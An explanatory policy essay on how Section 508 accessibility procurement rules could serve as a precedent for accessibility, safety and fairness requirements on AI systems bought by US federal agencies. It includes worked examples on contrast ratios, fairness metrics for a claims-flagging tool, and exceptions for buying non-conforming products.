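# Section 508 as a precedent for accessibility and safety requirements on AI sold to the US government

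## What Section 508 requires and how a federal technology purchase works

Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires US federal agencies to buy, build, maintain and use technology that people with disabilities can use. It covers websites, software, documents and hardware, together called information and communication technology (ICT). Agencies have had to apply the law to their purchases since June 2001, which provides 25 years of experience in using government buying to change commercial technology. This is a precedent for making accessibility, safety or fairness a condition of selling AI systems to the government.

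Section 508 requires federal agencies to give employees with disabilities access to information and data comparable to that of their colleagues. Members of the public with disabilities who seek information or services from an agency must also have comparable access. An agency need not comply fully where this would be an "undue burden", meaning significant difficulty or expense, but it must then supply the information some other way. National security systems are exempt. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs government-wide contracts, reprints the statute in *29 U.S.C. §794d. Electronic and Information Technology*.

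The duty applies before any particular person needs accessible technology. The Justice Department's *Information Technology and People with Disabilities* (2000) gives the example of an agency choosing an e-mail system. Even if the agency has no blind employees, it must consider whether each system works with a screen reader, a program that reads the screen aloud. If it doesn't, it may be unable to accommodate a blind employee later, whatever extra software it buys.

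All of these duties fall on agencies. The Justice Department has explained that the law does not cover a company's internal websites and office computers. A person who cannot use an agency's system can complain to the agency or sue it in federal court. A vendor is obligated only if it signs a contract that requires conformance, which means meeting every applicable requirement of a stated technical standard. If the contract omits that requirement, the agency is still responsible to the user but has little recourse against the vendor.

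### From guidelines to binding standards

Congress passed the first Section 508 in 1986. Blind workers had managed well with text-based computers because a screen reader could speak everything on the screen, but icons and the mouse were starting to exclude them. The provision directed GSA and a research institute in the Department of Education to develop guidelines for buying accessible electronic equipment. Agencies were supposed to comply, but according to the Justice Department, "little progress was made".

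Before 1998, Section 508 consisted of two subsections, both about guidelines, according to the US Code's amendment notes as published by CustomsMobile. It had no complaint procedure of its own. *Computer accessibility for federal workers with disabilities*, an early article for computer professionals, pointed out that the section covered direct federal purchases but not purchases by other recipients of federal money.

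The amendment of 7 August 1998 replaced that text and required the Access Board, a small federal agency, to write technical standards. The government then had to add those standards to the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the common rulebook for federal purchases, within six months of their publication. The amendment also let individuals with disabilities file complaints and lawsuits. The Board published its first standards on 21 December 2000, more than ten months after its deadline. Congress had meanwhile postponed enforcement, which began on 21 June 2001. The FAR rule took effect four days later.

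That rule, reprinted in the Justice Department's *Part VII. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's Section 508 Provisions* (2001), made accessibility part of planning a purchase, researching the market and describing what the agency needs. It covered new contracts and new orders under many existing ones. Its drafters estimated that it would affect about 17,550 contractors, 58 percent of them small businesses. They exempted most card purchases of up to $2,500, but only until January 2003, because they optimistically expected almost all products to comply within two years and manufacturers to label them as compliant. But they acknowledged that no uniform testing existed, and they supplied no standard contract clause.

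There is little evidence of what happened to purchasing that summer. Route Fifty's *ITAA* (2001) reported in April that the industry group ITAA predicted delays. Route Fifty's *Uphill toward 508* (2001) reported that by July agencies were buying software to help them make their websites accessible, and that nearly 300 vendors were due to exhibit at an accessibility fair at the National Institutes of Health. The purchases and the fair suggest that trade in specialist accessibility products had increased, but they are little evidence of whether ordinary office software had improved.

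The Access Board replaced its standards on 18 January 2017 and gave agencies a year to comply. The new version is built around the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) 2.0, an international standard, according to the U.S. Access Board's *Preamble to the Final Rule* (2017). In procurement, the preamble adds, the standards are "not self-enforcing" and take legal effect only when the FAR adopts them, which matters for any similar scheme. The statute allows six months for that. The FAR Council, the group of agencies that maintains the regulation, published its amendment on 11 August 2021, according to GSA's record, and it took effect on 10 September. The FAR therefore lagged for about four years behind the standards agencies were supposed to apply to their purchases.

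Oversight also lapsed. The 1998 amendment required the Attorney General to report on compliance every two years, but the Justice Department issued no such report between 2012 and 2023, according to *Justice Department Releases First Federal Web Accessibility Compliance Report in a Decade* (2023), a post by the accessibility company BOIA. A law enacted on 29 December 2022 added a yearly government-wide assessment, which GSA prepares and sends to Congress.

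The government is rewriting the whole FAR. GSA has already adopted a new Part 39, which covers technology, through a "deviation", an authorised departure from the published regulation. The new text, in the FAR Council's *FAR Overhaul*, keeps the Section 508 duties. Wakeman (2026) reported in *Federal acquisition overhaul moves from plan to proposed rules* that formal rulemaking had produced its first proposed rules by June 2026.

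### One purchase, from need to renewal

Suppose a benefits agency wants a new case-management system. Claims staff will use it to record decisions, and claimants will use it to upload documents and follow their cases. Both groups will include people who use screen readers, cannot use a mouse, or cannot hear the system's training videos.

The office that needs the system (the "requiring activity" in procurement rules) starts the process by working out which of the standards apply to the claimants' website, the staff software, the letters the system generates and the help desk. If it believes an exception applies, it must confirm that in writing for the contract file. The agency's Section 508 program manager can advise, but often has little time. GSA's *FY 2025 Section 508 Assessment Report* found that 35 of 60 agencies had only a part-time manager, who spent about nine hours a week on the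 work on average, and eight had none.

The office then does market research, looking at what vendors already sell and collecting their accessibility conformance reports (ACRs). An ACR is a completed copy of the Voluntary Product Accessibility Template (VPAT), an industry form on which a vendor reports how a product meets each requirement. In its buying guidance, GSA advises offices to find at least two possible products and record the vendor, version and model of each. The office should consider accessibility at this stage because it is still deciding whether to buy a finished product or commission one, and a shortlist with no accessible product is hard to fix later.

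The contracting officer, the federal official who can sign, change and end a contract, then issues a solicitation inviting offers. The solicitation should state the applicable accessibility requirements, the criteria for accepting the finished work and who will test it. For a finished product, the agency asks each bidder for an ACR. A custom product doesn't exist yet, so the agency asks instead for a testing plan and evidence that the bidder can build accessible software.

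Evaluation is the agency's best chance to check the bidders' claims. The evaluators read the ACRs and, following GSA's advice to "trust but verify", test the products before award. In this case they might have someone open a claim, attach a medical record and issue a decision using only a keyboard and a screen reader. If no commercial product fully conforms, the agency must buy the one that best meets the standards while still meeting its needs, and document why. It must also give people with disabilities another way to get the information.

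When the contracting officer signs the contract at award, any accessibility terms in it become binding on the vendor. Many agencies skip a full competition and place an order under an indefinite-quantity contract, a standing agreement that allows repeated orders. Such a contract may list products that do not conform to Section 508 standards, so a product's presence on a government-wide contract does not show that it is accessible. The agency must check conformance, or document an exception or exemption, when it places the order.

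The agency needs to test again at delivery, because the system it receives has been configured with its own forms, templates and workflows, which can introduce barriers that the vendor's standard product did not have. GSA recommends that agencies reject deliverables that fail, and that contracts require vendors to fix defects at their own expense. The system keeps changing after delivery, so GSA's guidance calls for testing each new version, and its assessment report recommends weighing accessibility performance when a contract comes up for renewal. By then the agency usually has less bargaining power than it had before award, because its staff know the system, its records are stored there, and switching to a competitor would take time and money.

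### Why a rule for buyers might change what vendors sell

Section 508 is meant to give manufacturers a financial reason to make accessible products, though they remain free to sell inaccessible ones. The Justice Department's *Executive Summary and Recommendations* says the law "does not directly regulate the technology industry" but creates an enormous financial incentive to design for accessibility, since vendors who neglect it are at a disadvantage in selling to agencies. Regulators expected the 2001 purchasing rule to shift demand from noncompliant products to compliant ones, and thought the benefits might extend to the rest of society. That is plausible for software in particular, because a vendor that has fixed its product for one large customer has little reason to maintain an inaccessible version for everyone else.

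A little arithmetic shows what the theory needs. Let V be the profit a vendor expects from federal sales and C the cost of making its product conform. Let d be the probability that an agency discovers a failure to conform, and r the probability that it then refuses the product. On federal sales alone, the investment pays when

d × r × V > C.

In an invented example, a vendor has $10 million of federal profit at stake and would have to spend $1 million to fix its product's accessibility failures. If agencies discover half of all failures and refuse one in ten of the products in which they find them, the vendor's expected loss from leaving the failures in place is $500,000, so doing nothing is cheaper. If agencies refuse half of those products, the expected loss rises to $2.5 million, and fixing the failures is cheaper. The expected loss is the profit at stake multiplied by the chances of discovery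 and refusal, so even a very large buyer has no leverage if it never refuses a product.

To discover defects, an agency needs a standard that a product can pass or fail. Otherwise, the agency and the vendor can argue indefinitely over what counts as a defect. The agency also needs credible information to distinguish a vendor that did the accessibility work from one that only filled in the form well. If it can't tell them apart, the honest vendor gains no advantage from its work.

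Section 508 gives vendors an incentive only if agencies might really refuse to buy their products, and the purchasing rules weaken that threat. An agency buying commercial products has to comply only with the standards that products on the market can meet. If every maker of case-management software neglects keyboard access, the agency will still buy from one of them. But once one vendor offers a fully conforming product that suits the agency's needs, its rivals lose the excuse that no such product is available. The strength of the incentive therefore depends a good deal on whether any vendor is willing to conform first.

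The government's buying power varies by market. The early article on the 1986 law called the federal government the largest computer customer in the world. A firm that now earns a small share of its revenue from agencies has less reason to meet federal requirements, unless other buyers want the same thing. The Access Board aligned its 2017 standards with international ones, including the European standard for public purchasing, partly because a larger market should attract more accessible products.

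### Vendor statements and outside assessment

Before an agency tests a product, most of what it knows about the product comes from the vendor. An ACR is a vendor statement, meaning a supplier's own declaration, made without an outside assessor, that its product meets a requirement. An outside assessment is a check by someone other than the vendor, which may be the agency itself, another agency or an independent laboratory. Section 508 does not require vendors to obtain one. GSA's guidance allows the agency to state in each solicitation whether the government will test the product or the contractor must have an independent third party test it.

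Vendor statements are inexpensive to produce, and the vendor knows its product better than anyone, but it also wants to make the sale. Agencies told GSA in the 2025 assessment that accessibility conformance reports (ACRs) remain inconsistent or unreliable, which leaves agencies to check the claims themselves. Outside assessment reduces the conflict of interest without always removing it, because a laboratory that the vendor chooses and pays has an incentive to keep the vendor's business.

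A vendor's own check can be more thorough than an outside expert's. The vendor may test every screen with disabled users, while the expert may only read the vendor's paperwork. GSA treats a paperwork review as only an indication and says that validating a claim requires hands-on testing with a repeatable method.

### How GSA assesses the agencies

The yearly GSA assessment is the main source of government-wide figures on Section 508, and it is also self-reported, in this case by the agencies under review. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which issues binding instructions to agencies, writes the questions with GSA and the Access Board. For fiscal year 2025, OMB sent them out on 30 April 2025 and accepted answers until 5 September. GSA published the results in March 2026 (U.S. Access Board, *General Services Administration Publishes Annual Governmentwide Section 508 Assessment*, 2026).

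Sixty agencies answered, along with 152 components (bureaus and offices inside 12 of those agencies). Another 43 agencies did not respond, including the Office of Personnel Management and the National Council on Disability. OMB and GSA checked the submissions for completeness and for impossible totals, such as more conforming items than tested ones, but nobody independently validated the answers.

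GSA turned the answers into two scores, each on a five-point scale. The implementation score combines policy, acquisition and testing practices, and is based mostly on questions about how often or how fully an agency does something. The conformance score, which only agencies receive, is the average of nine equally weighted measures. Five are the shares of tested hardware, software, documents, public web pages and internal web pages that fully conform, and the other four cover the agency's most-viewed pages, documents and videos.

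Some scoring choices affect how to read the results. "Not applicable" earns full marks, so the four agencies that buy no technology get perfect acquisition scores. Without them, the average would fall from 3.44 to about 3.33. In agencies' responses about their most-viewed content, GSA counted a blank cell as a pass. A zero for conformance can mean that everything an agency tested had a defect, or that it tested nothing. The conformance score covers only what agencies chose to test, so GSA warns that agencies that test a broad sample tend to report lower conformance than those that test a narrow one.

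## Choosing a standard that a product can pass or fail

Agencies can report what share of their web pages conforms only because the Section 508 standards give testers definite criteria to check. For websites, documents and software interfaces, the Access Board adopted 38 criteria from WCAG 2.0, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, published in 2008. Agencies buying AI have no comparable standard. The best-known AI standards mostly describe how a supplier should organise its work. A new Canadian standard also covers how a product should behave, but it sets almost no numerical limits.

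### How the Section 508 standards fit together

WCAG sorts its criteria into levels A, AA and AAA, from the most basic to the most demanding. The U.S. Access Board's *Revised 508 Standards and 255 Guidelines* require levels A and AA for public web pages, public documents and software interfaces. An agency's internal content has to conform only when it is official business and falls into a listed category, such as emergency notices, forms or training materials.

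The Board applied WCAG, a web standard, to other products by substituting words. For a PDF or a word-processor file, testers read "document" wherever WCAG has "page", and they skip four criteria that concern sets of web pages, such as consistent navigation. Where a task takes several steps, every step must conform. If a claimant at the benefits agency can use a keyboard to fill in the form but not to reach the submit button, the whole claims process fails the standard.

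The hardware chapter sets many physical limits that anyone can check with a ruler or a force gauge. A machine's controls must work with no more than 5 pounds of force. A control within easy side reach must sit between 15 and 48 inches above the floor. Lights may flash at most three times in any second, unless the flashes stay below thresholds that WCAG defines. The software chapter deals largely with whether a program passes the right information to assistive technology such as screen readers.

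Drafters can't foresee every product function, so the standards also contain nine functional performance criteria, which describe what a user must be able to do and leave the method open. A product with a visual mode of operation must offer at least one mode "that does not require user vision". Similar criteria cover hearing, speech, reach and fine motor control. The criteria apply where the hardware and software chapters don't address a function. A vendor may also depart from the technical rules if its alternative gives people with disabilities substantially equivalent or greater access, and agencies use the criteria to judge whether it does.

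This arrangement lets a standard from 2017 apply to products its drafters never considered, but it also makes the standard somewhat less precise. The ninth criterion requires features that make a product "simpler and easier" to use for people with limited cognitive, language and learning abilities. It doesn't specify how much simpler, or simpler than what, so a vendor could claim to meet it with almost any help button.

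### The contrast criterion, worked through

WCAG's rule on text contrast is about as close to a pure pass-or-fail test as the standards get. Pale grey text on a white page is hard to read for people with low vision, so the rule sets a minimum for the ratio

(L1 + 0.05) / (L2 + 0.05).

L1 is the relative luminance of the lighter colour and L2 is that of the darker, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. The added 0.05 allows for stray light on the screen. The ratio runs from 1, for two colours of equal luminance, to 21 for black on white. Ordinary text needs a ratio of at least 4.5, while large text (at least 18 point, or 14 point bold) needs at least 3.

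Take the grey that web designers write as #777777. The code sets the red, green and blue channels to 119 each, out of a possible 255, or 0.4667 as a fraction. Screens don't emit light in proportion to that fraction, so the tester converts it:

((0.4667 + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4 = 0.1845.

L2 is a weighted average of the three channels, which are equal in a grey, so here it is their shared value, 0.1845. White has a luminance of 1. The ratio is therefore 1.05 / 0.2345, or about 4.48, and the text fails. The next darker grey, #767676, has a luminance of 0.1812 and a ratio of about 4.54, so it passes. Few readers could tell the two greys apart, but any threshold will separate some nearly identical products.

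Even this rule left room for dispute. MacDonald's *WCAG reaches consensus on threshold colours* lists the results from eight tools that checked the grey #777777. Three failed it, and five passed it because they rounded its contrast ratio of 4.48 up to 4.5. A vendor and an agency could therefore have tested the same page in good faith and reached opposite results. The WCAG working group settled the matter on 27 October 2016, nearly eight years after WCAG 2.0 came out, by ruling that testers may not round. WebAIM, an organisation that trains web developers in accessibility, now warns them about this grey.

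Setting the threshold also meant deciding whom to protect. W3C's *Understanding SC 1.4.3 Contrast (Minimum) (Level AA)* starts from a ratio of 3, which earlier display standards recommended for people with normal sight. Researchers had found that people with 20/40 vision, which is typical at about age 80, lose contrast sensitivity by a factor of roughly 1.5, and 3 × 1.5 = 4.5. By the same reasoning, someone with 20/80 vision needs about 7, but WCAG puts that figure at level AAA, which Section 508 does not require. W3C expects people with still poorer sight to use assistive technology that raises the contrast. Text at the legal minimum may therefore be too faint for people whose sight is worse than 20/40 but who manage without such technology.

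### Criteria that need judgement

WCAG also requires images to have a text alternative, a description that a screen reader can speak, and the description must serve the same purpose as the image. Suppose the benefits agency's website shows a bar chart of waiting times. If the chart has no description, a simple program can detect the failure. If the description is "chart", the same program will pass it, though it tells a blind claimant nothing about waiting times. "Average wait fell from 40 days in January to 25 in June" is much better, but whether it is adequate depends on why the chart is there. A claimant probably needs only the trend, while staff planning workloads may need every month's figure, so two competent testers could disagree about whether the page passes.

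The hardware chapter has the same mixture. It requires the keys on a kiosk to "contrast visually" from their background but gives no figure, whereas text on a web page must reach a contrast ratio of 4.5:1. Video equipment must be good enough for people to communicate in sign language, which is sensible, but only a person who signs can really check it.

A good standard can include requirements that aren't numerical. A rule that only counted image descriptions would be easy to enforce, but a vendor could pass by describing every image as "chart". The text-alternative rule works fairly well as a purchasing requirement because it is narrow. Testers judge one image and one sentence, and can write down why they failed it. A demand that the whole product be "usable" would give the vendor much more to argue about.

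### What a conforming product can still get wrong

A page can pass the contrast test and still be hard to read. Testers take the colours from the page's code because the designer doesn't control how each user's screen smooths the edges of letters. W3C acknowledges that this smoothing can make text in thin fonts look much fainter, even if it passes the test. WebAIM lists colour pairs with a contrast ratio of almost exactly 4.5:1, including red on yellow, and says that many people find some of them not very readable.

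WCAG exempts logos and inactive controls from its contrast requirements, which leaves further gaps. On many forms the submit button stays pale until the user has completed every field, so a claimant with low vision may never notice it. High contrast is also a problem for some people with cognitive disabilities. WCAG allows but does not require sites to offer them paler colours, provided that users can switch back.

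These examples come from one of the most exact criteria in the standard, and they arise because WCAG measures properties of a page, such as colours, labels and the order in which the keyboard moves through a form, rather than whether a person can finish a task. The U.S. Access Board left that question to the agencies, which must identify, before buying a system, how people with disabilities will use it. A vendor can therefore meet every WCAG criterion in its contract and still deliver a system that prevents an employee from doing her job.

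### A standard that ages

The Access Board's first standards were in force for more than sixteen years before agencies had to follow the new ones, partly because the statute requires the Board to review the standards periodically but sets no interval. The Board then took a decade to replace them. It convened an advisory committee in 2006, published drafts for comment in 2010 and 2011, and formally proposed the new standards in 2015. WCAG 2.0 was eight years old by the time the Board issued the final rule. Its successor, WCAG 2.1, appeared in 2018, a few months after agencies had to start complying with the rule.

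WCAG 2.0 is still the federal reference. The U.S. Access Board's standards incorporate "specific editions" of outside documents, so a new version of WCAG does not apply until the Board writes another rule. The Board's *Celebrating 25 Years of Section 508 Standards* (2026), published in June, lists no revision after 2017. Disability World (2026) calls a second refresh of the standards overdue, since W3C released WCAG 2.2 in 2023. W3C published a working draft of WCAG 3 in March 2026, according to Healthcare Law Insights (2026).

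Other federal rules use a newer standard than Section 508 does. The Justice Department's rule for state and local governments uses WCAG 2.1 as its baseline. The health department's 2024 rule for organisations that it funds does too, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). The health department has postponed that rule by a year, to May 2027 for organisations with 15 or more employees and May 2028 for smaller ones. Once it applies, these organisations will have to meet a newer standard than the department itself.

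WCAG 2.0 has a contrast rule for text but none for icons or the lines in a graph. Version 2.1 added a rule for these, with a minimum contrast ratio of 3:1. A nearly invisible upload icon in the benefits agency's new system would fail the clinic's standard but could pass the agency's.

With a fixed edition, vendors know what they have to build, testers can agree on methods, and a company that made its product compliant last year isn't in breach when the standard is revised. Anything that conforms to WCAG 2.1 also conforms to 2.0, so a vendor can build to the newer version and still comply. But requiring only 2.0 gives vendors no reason to do so, and a scheme that relies on purchasing to improve products needs someone with a duty to raise the minimum on a schedule.

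### Rules for the supplier and rules for the product

Nearly everything in the Section 508 standards concerns the product. Grey text, for example, passes or fails the contrast requirement whether or not the vendor designed the product with disabled testers. AI standards, by contrast, have mostly developed as rules about the supplier's process, such as who is responsible for risk, what the supplier must assess, and what records it keeps.

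There are decent reasons to set rules for the supplier's process. An AI system may give different answers to the same question, its supplier may update it after the sale, and nobody can list all its uses in advance. A buyer who can't inspect every behaviour might reasonably ask whether the supplier looks for problems and fixes them. But a supplier can hold every meeting and complete every assessment and still sell a system that fails blind claimants. Compliance with a process rule is evidence about a product only to the extent that the process tends to produce good products, and somebody has to measure the products to find that out.

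The obvious American candidate is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. It groups the work into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and lists the qualities of a trustworthy system, such as safety, reliability, privacy and fairness with harmful bias managed. Under its entry on fairness, an organisation should evaluate bias and document the results, but the entry sets no level that the results must reach. A supplier that measured and documented a severe disparity would therefore satisfy it.

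NIST did not intend the framework as a test. It is voluntary, and its drafters wanted it to suit organisations of any size, in any sector, for any use. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page describes version 1.0 as under revision, and NIST had released no replacement by late November 2026. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. If an agency wrote "follow the NIST framework" into a contract today, the meaning of that requirement could change within a year. The agency would do better to name the edition, as the Access Board does.

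ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard first published in December 2023, is stricter in one respect, because a company can fail it. It sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organisation controls its AI work. An outside auditor can examine a company against these requirements and refuse a certificate, but the auditor is judging how the company manages AI. The benefits agency can learn from a certificate that its supplier has a procedure for assessing the effects of its systems, but not the error rate of the claims tool the agency is about to buy.

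NIST has started work that is closer to product measurement. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported in July that the agency would use exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas. In November, NIST invited comments on a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, NIST's current heading for its AI work, and "uplift" means how much a system adds to what people could do without it. Both projects could supply measurement methods for a safety standard. A buyer would still have to decide what grade is good enough, much as W3C had to choose a minimum contrast ratio of 4.5:1 after others had worked out how to calculate contrast.

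### Canada's attempt at both

The closest existing model for an AI counterpart to Section 508 is *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (CAN-ASC-6.2). Accessibility Standards Canada, a government body, published this first edition in December 2025 and plans to begin reviewing it within four years. The standard is voluntary, but organisations can use it to assess conformity.

It contains both product rules and process rules. The product rules require AI systems and their outputs to meet the relevant clauses of EN 301 549, the European accessibility standard, which Canada has adopted. Testers already know how to check those clauses. The process rules require organisations to involve people with disabilities throughout, pay them for testing, keep a public registry of harms and have neutral experts verify conformance before a purchase. An auditor could check most of these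 too, for example by confirming that the registry exists.

The difficulty is in the part on equity, which covers how an AI system treats people when it makes or informs decisions about them. Organisations must "validate and tune" systems to be comparably accurate, reliable and robust for people with disabilities and for others, and must report results for people with disabilities separately. The standard does not define "comparably", and it leaves the thresholds for unacceptable risk to be worked out with national disability organisations.

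The committee left out the numbers on purpose. It concedes in its introduction that precise, testable specifications best support compliance, but argues that people with disabilities are too diverse, and AI is changing too fast, for "technical precision" to work. It promises more exact guidance in later parts. One of its examples, a set of face-recognition data from 100,000 people, more than 90 percent of them without disabilities, supports the argument. An airline could properly use the data in a tool that helps flight attendants check passport photos, if a person can step in without delay. It would be improper to use the same data to control the entrance to a building with no human oversight or other way in. The acceptability of an AI system depends heavily on what an agency does with it, unlike the contrast ratio of a shade of grey on white, which is the same wherever it appears.

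That is a good argument against a single threshold for all AI, but a much weaker one against a threshold for one purchase, because the benefits agency knows what its system will decide, about whom, and what happens to a claimant when the system is wrong. If the agency asks only for "comparable" performance, it leaves those questions to the vendor, or to whoever has to settle the dispute later.

### Which equality a fairness rule requires

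Suppose the agency's new system includes an AI tool that flags claims likely to contain an error, so that staff can review them. The agency tests it on 1,000 claims from each of two groups. Half the claims in Group A contain an error, compared with a fifth in Group B. These shares are the groups' base rates. In both groups, the tool catches 80 percent of the claims with errors (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 20 percent of those without errors (its false positive rate). The figures are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any imperfect tool.

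| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with an error | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Sound claims | 500 | 800 |
| Of these, wrongly flagged | 100 | 160 |
| All flagged claims | 500 | 320 |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 50% |

The tool has the same sensitivity and false positive rate in each group, and it classifies 800 of every 1,000 claims correctly in both. A vendor could fairly report that its accuracy is "comparable", the word the Canadian standard uses. Yet the tool's flags are right four times out of five in Group A and only about half the time in Group B.

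The reason is easiest to see in odds:

odds that a flag is right = odds of an error in the group × (sensitivity / false positive rate).

The last term is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 for both groups. In Group A the odds of an error are 1 to 1, so the odds that a flag is right are 4 to 1, or 80 percent. In Group B the odds of an error are 1 to 4, so the odds that a flag is right are 1 to 1, or 50 percent. If the base rates differ and the tool makes some mistakes of both kinds, its flags will be more reliable for one group than the other even when its error rates are the same for both.

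The vendor could make the flags equally reliable in both groups by cutting the false positive rate in Group B to 5 percent. The tool would then wrongly flag 40 sound claims there, alongside the 160 real errors, and 80 percent of its flags would be right. But an honest claimant in Group A would be four times as likely to face a review as one in Group B. The tool would probably also miss more errors in Group B, because a tool that flags more cautiously usually catches fewer of them. As it stands, the tool would also fail a rule requiring it to flag the same share of each group, since it flags 50 percent of Group A and 32 percent of Group B.

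The choice depends on what a flag does. If a flag stops someone's payments until staff have checked the claim, the agency should probably care most about the false positive rate, which is an honest claimant's risk of having payments stopped by mistake. If staff treat the flag as evidence against the claimant, the share of flags that are wrong matters more, and the agency would be wise to tell staff what it is. No laboratory can make this choice for the agency. The word "unbiased" does not settle it either, and in the federal unbiased AI principles it mainly refers to truthfulness and political neutrality.

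A tool could, for example, pass or fail a requirement that, among claims without errors, the share flagged must not differ by more than two percentage points between claimants with and without disabilities. The agency would still need a way to sample the claims and to know which claimants have disabilities. Many claimants won't have told the agency, and Accessibility Standards Canada warns that disability data can easily identify the person it describes.

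The Canadian committee raises a more fundamental objection to any such rule. Even when the training data includes people with disabilities in their true proportion, many of them differ from most other people in it and from one another. A tool could meet the two-point limit on average and still be consistently wrong about a claimant with a rare condition. The committee's remedy is to require informed consent and an equivalent alternative, such as a decision by a person with the relevant expertise. An agency can put these requirements in a contract beside the numerical limit, and a tester can check the alternative by requesting a human decision and timing it.

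## Writing the requirement into a purchase and granting exceptions

Few purchases have to meet every Section 508 requirement. The 5-pound limit on the force needed to operate a physical control doesn't apply to a website, and the requirements for web pages may not apply to a badge printer. Agency staff therefore have to identify which requirements apply before they issue the solicitation. At this stage they may also decide that the agency can lawfully buy something that doesn't meet all of those requirements.

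### Picking out the requirements

The acquisition regulation leaves this selection largely to the agency. The new Part 39, in the *FAR Overhaul*, requires purchases to meet the "applicable" standards but, like the 2001 rule, contains no standard accessibility clause. The FAR Council posted this model text, which arranges the accessibility rules by the stage of the purchase, on 12 June 2025 (*New Model Deviation Text Posted*, 2025). It has not yet repealed the old text, which remains in the March 2026 edition of the regulation as *Subpart 39.2*. Until the rulemaking ends, contracting officers have to know which version their agency follows, though the basic duty is the same in both.

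GSA's Accessibility Requirements Tool (ART) automates a checklist of which standards apply and generates matching solicitation language, but the result depends on what the official enters. If the benefits agency lists its claimants' website and staff software but forgets the letters the system generates, the vendor can meet the contract with a system that sends blind claimants letters they can't read.

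In fiscal year 2025, 48 percent of agencies told GSA that they "almost always" include all applicable accessibility requirements in technology solicitations, meaning at least 90 percent of the time. Another 15 percent said they rarely or never do. A smaller share, 38 percent, almost always consider Section 508 earlier, during market research. Excluding the four agencies that buy no technology, the share that almost always include the requirements is about 52 percent, and the share that almost always consider Section 508 in market research is about 41 percent.

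The gap between the two figures matters because an agency that skips the research may learn only when the offers arrive that no product meets its requirements. By then, granting an exception is the easiest way to stay on schedule.

### Checking solicitations by machine

GSA used to look for missing requirements by hand. Its staff reviewed a random 1 percent of solicitations over six to twelve months, according to Federal News Network's *How GSA uses AI to keep agencies on the right side*. They then wrote to the agencies whose solicitations fell short and asked them to fix contracts they had already awarded, but could not track whether the agencies did. Meanwhile, agencies were posting at least 500 new solicitations a day on FedBizOpps, then the government's main site for advertising contracts.

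GSA therefore built the Solicitation Review Tool (SRT), which picks out technology solicitations and predicts whether each complies with Section 508. Its developers trained the tool on 1,000 solicitations that GSA had already reviewed by hand. They then ran it daily for about nine months while accessibility experts checked its predictions. Marina Fox, the GSA official who described the project, said it was 95 percent accurate.

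GSA does not appear to have published the share of solicitations in which the tool found requirements missing, which would be the most useful result. Fox described compliance as low but gave no figure, so the agencies' own estimates are the best government-wide evidence available.

The accuracy figure could also hide many false alarms. If one solicitation in ten were deficient, a tool that judged 95 percent of both kinds correctly would wrongly flag about one sound solicitation for every two deficient ones it caught. GSA also built the model around key words, which suits it to detecting solicitations that never mention accessibility. It would probably have more trouble detecting one that cites the web standards but omits the ones for documents.

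GSA has since added an upload feature, linked the tool more closely to ART, and begun work on features that use large language models (LLMs). The upload feature should help agencies check a draft before they publish it, which was one of Fox's original aims. An agency warned at that point can fix the draft with a few edits, whereas after award the vendor can reasonably ask for more money to do work that the contract left out.

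### Three grounds for buying a product that falls short

Even when a solicitation includes every requirement, an agency can buy a product that doesn't meet them all if any of three grounds applies. The new Part 39 calls these grounds "exemptions" and reserves "exceptions" for purchases outside the rules, such as national security systems and technology that a contractor buys for its own use. GSA's assessment uses the more common term, "exceptions," for the three grounds.

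The first exception is undue burden, which the agency must judge against the resources available to the program buying the product. A cost that would be an undue burden for a small grants office may therefore not be one for a national benefits program.

The fundamental alteration exception applies when conformance would change the nature of the product. Software that trains airport staff to spot weapons in X-ray images might qualify, because it would no longer teach that skill if spoken descriptions replaced the images. The exception would cover only the images, so the login page, menus and score reports would still have to conform.

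The "best meets" exception applies when no commercial product fully conforms and the agency buys the one that comes closest to conforming while meeting its needs. The *FAR Overhaul* requires the office that needs the product to write a determination describing the market research, listing the requirements the product can't meet and explaining the choice. The agency must provide an alternative means of access under all three exceptions.

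### Choosing between two imperfect products

Suppose the benefits agency finds two case-management systems that do everything it needs, and neither fully conforms. The figures below are invented.

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| WCAG criteria failed | 4 | 1 |
| Where it fails | Supervisors' monthly reports | Claimants' document upload |
| The barrier | Charts and tables that a screen reader can't interpret | An upload button that only a mouse can reach |
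| People affected | 2 supervisors | About 1,000 claimants a year |
| Alternative means | Staff send the figures in an accessible file | Staff take documents by post or phone |
| Staff time a year | About 12 hours | About 330 hours |

Product A is the better choice because it inconveniences two employees whom the agency can easily help, while Product B stops 1,000 people a year from completing a claim on their own. The written determination should give this comparison as the reason. The regulation assigns no weights to the criteria, so another agency could choose Product B because it fails fewer of them and produce a file that looks just as complete.

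Suppose that a third system, Product C, conforms fully. If it also meets the agency's needs, the agency can't use the "best meets" exception to buy Product A. To reject Product C because it costs $2 million more, the agency would have to claim undue burden and show that the program can't reasonably afford it. If Product C can't import the agency's old records, the agency can use "best meets" only if importing them is a real need rather than a convenience. The office that wants the product usually decides this itself, so the definition of its needs is the easiest part of the process to abuse.

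### How often agencies use the exceptions

In the 2025 assessment, GSA counted 979 authorised "best meets" exceptions, 45 for undue burden and 34 for fundamental alteration, with eight agencies reporting each type. "Best meets" exceptions made up about 93 percent of the total. Where agencies keep records, the usual reason they give for buying an inaccessible product is that they found no conforming one on the market, and they seldom cite cost.

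The 979 is almost certainly an undercount, because about half of agencies don't track exceptions. The figure also doesn't show that the eight agencies buy worse technology than the rest, since they may just be the ones that record their exceptions. An agency with no recorded exceptions could have bought only conforming products, or bought inaccessible ones without recording the exceptions.

Agencies have a worse record on alternative means. About 67 percent told GSA they do not create or maintain the required plans. In the example above, the agency would have bought Product A lawfully, but the two supervisors would have to discover the problem themselves and ask for help.

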